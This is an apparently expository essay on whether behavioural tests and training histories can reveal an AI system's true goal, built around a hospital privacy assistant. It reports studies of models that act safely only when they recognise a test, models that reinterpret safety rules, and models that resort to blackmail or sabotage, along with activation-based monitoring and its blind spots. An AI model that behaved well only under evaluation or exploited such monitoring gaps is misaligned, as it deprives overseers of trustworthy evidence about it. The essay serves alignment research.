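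Treatment 1 is known to cure types 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of all patients. Treatment 0 is known to cure 0.2 and might also cure the unobserved 0.6, for a total of 0.8. In its worst case, treatment 1 is therefore worse by 0.4, which is what happens in model B. Treatment 0 is worse by 0.8 in its worst case, where it cures only 0.2 and treatment 1 cures everyone. Neither treatment beats the other under every model, so the observer can't rule out either.

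The condition is easier to satisfy when the new situation was already common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of patients in training had controlled blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured 80 per cent of them while treatment 0 cured 20 per cent. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 72 per cent of all patients in training, and treatment 0 at most 28 per cent, so the observer could be certain that the system would not choose treatment 0.

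Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the system in several environments, or knowing something about the causes at work, narrows the range of models. But if the system learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed in some unspecified way, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

All this assumes that we know the goal. The researchers also consider a system that has internalised its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are measured as healthy are also healthy by the system's idea, the worst-case deficits in the example grow to at most 0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two ideas are related, the deficits can reach 1, the largest possible value, and we learn nothing from the observations. A tester trying to detect a proxy is usually unsure of this relation.

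Some values depend on beliefs that behaviour hardly constrains. On one account, a decision is fair to someone if they would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour can never show whether it believes its decisions are fair in this sense. If 70 per cent of a group do well under a decision, the system might believe that any share of them, from none to all of the group, would have done well as members of the other group.

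In the hospital example, the same behaviour can come from a mistaken belief or from a different goal. Suppose the hospital starts to alter ages slightly before it shares records, and the assistant then releases the village record. The assistant might care about preventing identification and believe that altered ages are enough protection. Or it might care about something else and know that the neighbours would still recognise the patient from the disease.

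### Systems that recognise tests

The results so far assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any dependence of behaviour on a signal that correlates with the test. A system could meet this definition without thinking "this is a test", for example if it behaves differently when records follow a certain template and all the tester's records follow that template.

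The paper's main result concerns normative indistinguishability, which occurs when two different hypotheses about a system's goals predict the same observations in a test. The result assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the hypotheses include systems that respond to signs of a test, and that at least two hypotheses agree in every tested situation but diverge elsewhere. Every possible set of test results then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish between the hypotheses.

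The last assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, so the theorem is less surprising than its name suggests. Its implications for testing are more important. A tester who worries about ordinary proxies can keep adding situations until the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. That would not reliably expose an assistant whose goal is "prevent identification during tests, and otherwise withhold serious diagnoses". It would pass the held-out test, most of the counterfactual ones, and a thousand more like them, as long as it could recognise them as tests. Even the statement that nobody will ever find out who released a record might reveal the test, since real requests rarely include such a promise.

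A small simulation in the paper illustrates this. Agents have to cross a bridge over lava, and during the evaluation the bridge always has guardrails. One agent avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 evaluation runs each, the safe agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In a second environment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the safe agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other about 48 per cent.

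Santos-Grueiro wrote those agents by hand, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples to show that a language model can behave the same way. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told it was being evaluated and a label meaning "comply" when told it was deployed. When the instructions used the exact wording from training, it chose the right label every time on new prompts.

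The model did much worse when the announcements were reworded. Across 2,880 reworded cases, it produced the right label 15.9 per cent of the time and no valid label in two thirds of cases. When it did produce a valid label, it almost always refused, doing so for 458 of the 1,440 announcements of an evaluation and 501 of the 1,440 announcements of deployment. It had apparently learned to react to particular phrases, without any general ability to tell a test from real use.

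The experiment therefore shows that a model can be trained to behave well only when it sees a particular sign of a test. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such models. Santos-Grueiro argues that the ease of the training undermines the common reply that neural networks favour simple solutions and would avoid rules that depend on the test. But the training data explicitly rewarded the model for following such a rule. A network might learn a complicated rule quickly when its training data require one, and still avoid it when a simpler rule also fits the data.

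The paper also contains a more hopeful result. A system can change its behaviour between tests and deployment only to the extent that it can tell them apart. If $V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, and $I$ is the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I},$$

provided that tests and deployment are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the only clue lets the assistant guess correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then carries about 0.02 units of information (measured in nats), and the assistant's rate of releasing records can differ between the two settings by at most about 20 percentage points. If the clue is worthless, there can be no difference.

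A tester can try to make test records harder to recognize by putting them into the assistant's ordinary queue, in the ordinary format and at a natural rate. But the records that best separate the candidate goals are often unusual, which can itself reveal the test. Twenty records from tiny villages in one afternoon may make an excellent held-out test, but any assistant could tell that they weren't normal work. It would be better to spread them over several months, and to look in the archive for real records on which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

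Santos-Grueiro recommends also collecting evidence from inside the network, because two systems that behave identically in a test may compute their decisions differently. This does not establish whether probes can tell such systems apart.

### What the results leave open

These results show that we can't be certain a system which passes its tests has the right goal, but they don't show that it probably has the wrong one. Lemma 1 shows only that training "may" output a misgeneralizing agent. It equally allows training to output an assistant that protects privacy except on Tuesdays in 2031, because that assistant would also score perfectly in training. Nobody expects this, but the lemma doesn't distinguish absurd possibilities from likely ones.

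The impossibility results also depend on allowing a rich set of hypotheses, without restrictions like the one we used in the held-out test. There, a handful of records reduced 256 possible rules to two only because we assumed that the assistant's decisions depended on three features. Santos-Grueiro accepts that limiting the set of policies enough could make the goal identifiable again. Large language models are far too flexible to be limited this way, so the restriction has to come from some reason to think certain goals unlikely.

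Behaviour alone can't settle what people care about either. No amount of observation proves that a privacy officer cares about patients rather than about keeping her job. Hospitals still hire privacy officers, partly because they know a good deal about what people tend to care about and how they come to care about it. Developers know less about what training tends to produce, so their expectations about an AI system deserve less confidence. Whether we can dismiss the other goals that fit a system's behaviour may depend mainly on whether we think training strongly favours simple, sensible goals or often produces proxies.

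Tests can also change the odds between the goals they don't rule out. If the intended goal would always lead the assistant to pass a test, and a rival goal would do so only one time in ten, a pass multiplies the odds of the intended goal over the rival by ten. If the rival would also always lead to a pass, the odds don't change. The impossibility results are about rivals of this second kind, and a tester can reduce their number by adding situations in which they would make the assistant fail.

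### A goal that never comes apart from the intended value

Suppose an assistant's goal led to the right decision in every possible situation, including those nobody will ever construct. It's unclear whether that goal could still be a proxy.

On the definition used so far, an assistant disposed to protect privacy in every possible case could not be pursuing a proxy, because a proxy can diverge from the intended value outside training. This conclusion fits a dispositional view of the mind. In discussing whether AI systems have beliefs, Friedl and colleagues contrast dispositionalist theories, which define a belief by its correspondence to behaviour, with representationalist theories, which focus on internal representations. If we extend the dispositionalist view to goals, such an assistant has the goal of protecting privacy, however it works inside. Shah and colleagues' minimal notion of a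 goal leads to the same conclusion.

A representationalist could disagree. The assistant that receives 9 points for opening a record and loses 10 for closing it makes the same decisions as an ordinary assistant in every environment, but its reward concerns opening and closing files as well as privacy. This difference can matter if someone changes the assistant, because the bonus and the penalty cancel only when the discount rate is 0.9. If further training reduced the rate to 0.5, the penalty would be worth 5 points at the moment of opening, while the bonus would still be worth 9. The assistant would then gain 4 points each time it opened a record, so it would have a reason to open records that nobody had asked for.

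The dispositionalist can reply that retraining is one more situation, so the two goals did not match in every possible situation. This is fair, but it makes the condition much harder to satisfy, since the goals must agree after every change to the system as well as on every input. A tester who has seen one version of the assistant sort a few hundred records has far too little evidence to conclude that they do.

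## What the training history adds

When two goals would both lead a system to pass a test, the odds between them depend on what we believed before the test, and the training history is one of the few sources of evidence for those prior beliefs. Suppose developers had trained 20 assistants in the same way as the hospital's, and found that five protected patients from identification while 15 followed the diagnosis. The odds that the hospital's assistant has the intended goal would then start at 1 to 3. A pass that multiplied those odds by ten would bring them to 10 to 3, a probability of about 77 per cent. If 15 had protected patients and five had followed the diagnosis, the same pass would bring the probability to about 97 per cent.

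The impossibility results assume that training could produce any agent that performs perfectly. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these agents than others, and researchers have begun to measure which.

### Maze agents with one or two past goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy further on a different red or black goal. The main analysis used 108 agents: the 12 originals and the 96 copies.

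They tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects, including some colours and shapes it had never seen. There were 276 pairs of objects, and for each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference between scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the rest, leaving out near-ties. (This average also covers 190 agents from an extended set, which added unrewarded distractor objects to the mazes.)

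Such consistency is not evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal. Suppose the developers wanted the agent to choose red objects but trained it only on red crosses. If it then reliably chooses a blue cross over a red ring, it has coherent preferences but the wrong goal.

Some features influenced the agents' later choices much more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

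Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first to find a blue diamond and later to find a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although finding either earned no reward in the second stage.

Finally, agents learned to value a new feature less when it appeared with one they already valued. If both goals were red, for example, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent valued the new shape much less than it would have without the earlier training on red. Reversing the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

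The hospital's assistant could have a similar past. Suppose it had earlier been trained to sort patients by urgency, and so already gave weight to serious diagnoses when its privacy training began. Every record marked "withhold" was both serious and traceable. If the maze results carry over, the privacy training would have strengthened the assistant's response to seriousness and taught it relatively little about traceability. Earlier training in spotting identifiable patients would have had the opposite effect.

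### Predicting preferences from the history

Brown and Young also developed a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the experiment, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks.
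2. Describe the agent by a list of ten numbers, $w$, and calculate the value it places on an object as $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. If there are two objects, $a$ and $b$, it reaches $a$ first with probability $e^{v_a}/(1+e^{v_a}+e^{v_b})$.
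4. Simulate the first training stage by changing $w$ in small steps that increase $p + \tau h(p)$. The entropy $h(p)$ is highest when $p$ is one half, so a larger $\tau$ represents an agent that pursues its goal less reliably.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. All the agents share the same 57 settings.

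Without distractors, the simulated training stops changing $w$ once the value of the goal reaches $1/\tau$. The result of a completed stage is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi.$$

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks, and the rest of the formula divides it among the features. For example, suppose every feature starts at 0 and gains value at the same rate without affecting the others, and $\tau$ is 0.5, so training continues until the goal is worth 2.

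| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, which it splits equally between red and cross. If we read "red" as "serious" and "cross" as "traceable", the same arithmetic describes the assistant that first learned to sort patients by urgency. It would react three times as strongly to a serious diagnosis as to a traceable record.

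With near-ties again left out, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs. The figure was 79.03 per cent when the calculation ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young had fitted the method to these same agents, but its average error hardly increased when they held out a quarter of the training histories. Settings fitted only to agents with one training stage also did far better than chance at predicting the preferences of agents with two stages.

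A simpler version of the method that used only the last training stage got 77.28 per cent of pairs right. Another, which used both stages but not their order, got 87.10 per cent. The earlier stage therefore mattered, but for these agents, knowing what the stages were helped much more than knowing which came first.

The experiments used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each history. The preference for shapes reflects a known bias of that kind of network. I expect a language model to find some features easier to learn than others too, but a tester can't tell from these results whether seriousness is one of them.

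### When language models acquire their values

A language model is first pretrained on a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the values models express through the second and third of these stages. They took four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. During training they regularly saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated whether each answer supported, opposed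 or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications, and the agreement was 92 per cent.

For each stance, the researchers measured how much its average probability changed and how much of the training it took to get close to its highest or lowest value. When they fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training. With Alpaca, neutrality rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. The models were picking up the slant of their data. Of the examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca, though people use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

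Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed these values little, with exceptions such as climate change, where support rose by 0.27 with one of the three training algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the general stability to the data, because the better and worse answers in a pair tended to express similar values and differ mostly in style. They then built 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. Training to prefer the supportive answers raised support on immigration by 0.53 with the DPO algorithm but still barely changed it with PPO. So before ruling out preference training as a cause, a tester needs to check which algorithm the developers used and whether the answers in their pairs differed in the value at issue.

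Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The team applied supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families or future versions of Gemini.

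### Dating a change and tracing it to data

A hospital that has kept its assistant's checkpoints can find out when a decision changed. The tester should give each checkpoint the four kinds of record for which the candidate goals lead to different decisions, and separately ask it who could identify the patient.

Suppose the assistant started to withhold traceable records of minor complaints at checkpoint 40. If its answers about who could identify the patient also became accurate then, it may have applied the same goal with a better understanding of the facts. But if those answers had been accurate since checkpoint 10, and the hospital began retraining on complaints just before checkpoint 40, that retraining is a more likely cause.

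With 64 checkpoints, the tester could find where the behaviour changed in six rounds by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. This only works if the behaviour changed once and stayed changed, so testing every checkpoint is safer when practical.

The date narrows the search to the data the assistant was trained on between two checkpoints. To find out whether the complaints caused the change, the hospital can repeat the next part of the training from checkpoint 39 without the complaints. It should also do a second run from the same checkpoint without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. If the change disappears only in the first run, the complaints probably caused it.

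If the change survives, the complaints may still have contributed, because other examples could teach the same thing less obviously. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of an undesirable trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Activations can also help trace a change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses them to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning.

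### Narrow training with broad effects

The data that caused a change may have nothing to do with privacy. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the models learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

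*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning produces a generally misaligned model more readily than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites evidence that training on specific positive traits can likewise improve a model's conduct across a variety of tests, but also that training on beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

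The tester should compare the assistant's performance on unrelated tasks before and after the change. If the assistant also became reluctant to book appointments or explain a bill, it has probably become more cautious in general, and its decision about the village record is weak evidence that it understands privacy better. If it became more considerate towards patients in all its work, that broad change would be compatible with refinement.

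### The same examples with different reasons

Several experiments from 2026 kept the demonstrated behaviour the same and varied the reasons given for it. The hospital's situation is similar. Its labels fit two goals, but the developers might also have trained the assistant on a document that explains the labels.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the second's by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

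They also examined a failure that resembles refinement, in which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases after training on bare rules, 12 per cent after training on more detailed rules, and 2 per cent after training on rules with explanations of their purpose. An assistant that has learned only the rule "withhold names" may be more likely to reinterpret it this way than one that has also learned the rule's purpose.

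Including reasons in training examples can also make good behaviour generalize further. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It gave in 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The assistant resisted in both sets of examples, but the second set's answers may also have been better in other ways.

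In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to box its answers to maths questions. It then boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When every training answer began by saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the share rose to 94.5 per cent. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5 per cent, and the researchers can't explain why. Much of the apparent effect of giving a reason may therefore have little to do with its content.

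The effect can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about dispatchers who either maximize profit or follow an egalitarian charter. They then fine-tuned the models to assign ships to trade routes, using 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

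They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Yet in conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. When reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning, the effect weakened even without unambiguous conflicts in the data. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose profit.

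So if the hospital's developers had trained the assistant on an explanation of its privacy labels, the assistant should be somewhat more likely to have learned the intended goal. The hospital should then search any later training data for labels that conflict with the explanation. If 1,000 new records included 20 untraceable ones that staff withheld because of a serious diagnosis, those 20 might influence the assistant more than the whole policy document. Asking the assistant about its policy might not reveal the change.

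### Where the history misleads

A hospital that buys a language model rarely knows what was in its pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues believe that pretraining largely caused the blackmail and sabotage in their tests. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, and they suspect that when it had to act on its own, it fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. When a record is unlike any in its fine-tuning data, the hospital's assistant might similarly fall back on some common idea of medical secrecy, in which serious illnesses matter most.

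Even with all of a model's training data, reviewers may not be able to tell what the model learned from it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues, who showed that models can acquire a trait from subtle statistical patterns in data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. If another AI system wrote some of the assistant's training examples, that system could pass on a habit that no reviewer would notice by reading them.

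A tester also can't assume that the effects of early training last. The maze agents kept their first goals, but de la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase much of a language model's safety training. At its worst point, a model trained only on examples lost 88 per cent of the improvement from safety training, while one that had first been trained on explanatory documents lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

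Small experiments can also mislead because small models may not respond to training that affects larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that their explanatory documents strongly affected larger models but had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion parameters, at any amount they tested. If the hospital trained small models with different histories to see which goals they learn, as Brown and Young did with their agents, it could conclude that explaining its privacy policy was pointless.

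## Activation directions that track changes of character

The hospital can compare both the decisions and the activations of its assistant's checkpoints. Suppose the assistant began withholding more records after the hospital retrained it on complaints. It might have become more considerate towards patients or more anxious about criticism, and its decisions could look the same either way. Researchers measure such changes by finding an activation direction for a character trait, then calculating how far the model's activations moved along it between two checkpoints.

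### How to build a persona vector

Researchers call an activation direction for a character trait a persona vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with several thousand activations for every token (a word or part of a word), and a persona vector belongs to one layer. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that it needs only the name of a trait and a short description. The usual procedure has five steps:

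1. A language model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how strongly each response expresses the trait, and the researchers discard responses that didn't follow their instruction.
4. The researchers average the model's activations over each remaining response, at one layer.
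5. They subtract the mean for the responses that suppress the trait from the mean for those that express it.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) looked for an activation direction for altruism. It kept a pair of responses only if a judge scored the altruistic one at least 50 and the other below 50, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The persona vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j,$$

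where $S^+$ is the set of responses that express the trait, $S^-$ is the set that suppress it, and $a_i$ is the average activation during response $i$. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subjects of the questions. It keeps everything that differs between them, which may include more than the trait. If the considerate responses were also longer, the vector would partly represent length.

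To check what a vector does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations $h$ while it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Lambert describes a model steered towards "evil" that gives slightly worse ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$ and produces extreme content in an enthusiastic tone at $\alpha = 2.5$.

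To measure a change, researchers give the same neutral prompts to two checkpoints, average the activations of each, and project both averages onto the direction. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used 115 prompts and took the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. If $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the shift is

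$$\Delta s = \bar{h}_{\text{later}} \cdot d - \bar{h}_{\text{earlier}} \cdot d.$$

Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only two numbers. The hospital's considerate responses average (5, 6) and its inconsiderate ones average (2, 2), so the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). On neutral prompts, checkpoint 39 averages (10, 0) and checkpoint 40 averages (12, 1). Their projections onto $d$ are 6 and 8, so the assistant moved 2 units towards consideration.

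Nghiem and colleagues divide such shifts by the length of the original activation to compare models whose activations differ greatly in scale. Here that length is 10, so the shift would be 20 per cent. If checkpoint 40 had averaged (12, −1.5) instead, the average activation would have moved further overall, by 2.5 units rather than about 2.2, but not at all along this direction.

### The Assistant Axis

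The prompts need to be the same for both checkpoints because a model's position also depends on its input. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, trickster and ghost, and paired each instruction with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they averaged the activations from responses in which the model really played it. They also collected similar responses from the model as its ordinary self.

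The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it acts as its ordinary self minus its average activation across the roles it plays. This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed from one another. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Models steered away from the Assistant end adopted other identities more readily. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to be an economist.

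The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis.

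None of this movement involved retraining. So if a tester measured checkpoint 39 on routine records and checkpoint 40 on messages from distressed patients, the shift might come entirely from the difference in prompts.

Lu and colleagues tested whether position predicted harm by opening 2,750 conversations with a role and an innocent question, then following each opening with 440 different harmful requests. The correlation between the model's position after the first turn and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, but models far from it could have very different characters. For example, the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far away, but the demon was more harmful.

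They also tried limiting the movement, a technique they call activation capping. With $v$ now standing for the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the lowest position they allowed, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the minimum is 6, the rule adds 2 units along the axis when the model is at 4 and changes nothing when it is at 6 or above. Capping at several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In one conversation, the uncapped Llama model encouraged a distressed user to leave the world behind, while the capped model suggested connecting with other people.

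This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour. But the axis measures how closely a model matches its usual character, and that character may have the wrong goal. The hospital's assistant could be at the extreme Assistant end of the axis and still withhold every serious diagnosis. The researchers note that they tested no frontier models and that some of the Assistant's character may not correspond to a single direction.

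### When trait directions form and how they change

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text.

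Directions extracted after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining still strengthened the corresponding traits when added to the finished model. Humour was harder to steer and barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The results broadly carried over to Apertus-8B, another open model, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. However, its early directions for evil had almost no effect on the finished model.

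The directions also changed a lot during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. If a model moved 10 units along the final direction, a tester using the early vector would record a shift of only 3. The early vector would also pick up movements unrelated to the final direction. A vector that is good enough to steer a trait can therefore still measure it poorly.

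The vector for a trait also depends on how researchers elicit the trait. For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared descriptions of Alex with dialogues and short stories. All three produced vectors that worked, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5. Steering with the vector from descriptions produced more attacks provoked by a threat to someone's ego, while the vector from dialogues produced more harm in the name of moral ideals and very little sadism. Changing the judge had much less effect, with similarities of at least 0.93 between vectors based on two different judges.

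A tester looking for consideration towards patients should therefore elicit it in several ways. A vector based on conversations with patients might capture a warm tone, while one based on decisions about records might capture discretion, which matters more to the hospital.

### Directions for emergent misalignment

The clearest use of these measurements so far is to detect emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared models trained with LoRA on insecure code with models trained the same way on secure code. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The paper measured the cosine similarity between each model's overall movement and a direction for a misaligned persona. The similarity was between 0.11 and 0.15 after training on insecure code and about zero after training on secure code.

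Both kinds of training moved the models about equally along a second direction, which was meant to show a loss of alignment. A tester who measured only that direction would have suspected the harmless training too. The training method also mattered, since training all the weights on insecure code moved the model away from the misaligned persona instead of towards it.

Nghiem and colleagues combined seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models on four datasets and fitted a predictor that used shifts along these directions to estimate how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from training on three other datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints that were dangerous by their standard and wrongly flagged 5 of the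 other 251.

The choice of directions was important:

| Directions used by the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| The seven alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

A predictor based on a single vector for evil missed 3.7 per cent but raised 64 false alarms. So a profile of several traits can distinguish changes that look the same on a single trait.

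The predictor usually gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, its warning came before the behaviour became dangerous in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer resources than testing behaviour at every checkpoint. It needed recalibrating for some new models. One version, applied to a larger Qwen model, missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4 per cent of them afterwards. The predictor didn't work reliably on models that were already misaligned when training began.

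Smaller components of a model's activations show more about what changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that most of the components had no apparent connection to alignment. Among the others, training that caused emergent misalignment strengthened those for manipulation, sarcasm and roleplay, and weakened those for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

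Some changes may not appear as a shift. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) estimated how many directions a model uses to distinguish the characters it can play. At the final layer, the number was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. If the characters become harder to tell apart while their average stays the same, measuring the average will miss the change.

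### What a shift says about refinement

A trait is a general way of behaving, while a goal is what the system is trying to bring about. A very considerate assistant could have either of the hospital's two main candidate goals. It might protect patients from identification, or it might withhold serious diagnoses because it learned in training that considerate people keep quiet about them. A shift towards consideration that we would expect under both goals is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

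Legitimate refinement can move activations too. If the developers taught the assistant why identification harms patients, we would expect it to become more considerate in general. In a control experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. The harmless answers left misalignment below half a per cent, yet in one model they moved activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones did. The total distance was therefore a poor measure of misalignment, but the pattern of movement across the seven traits still distinguished the two kinds of training.

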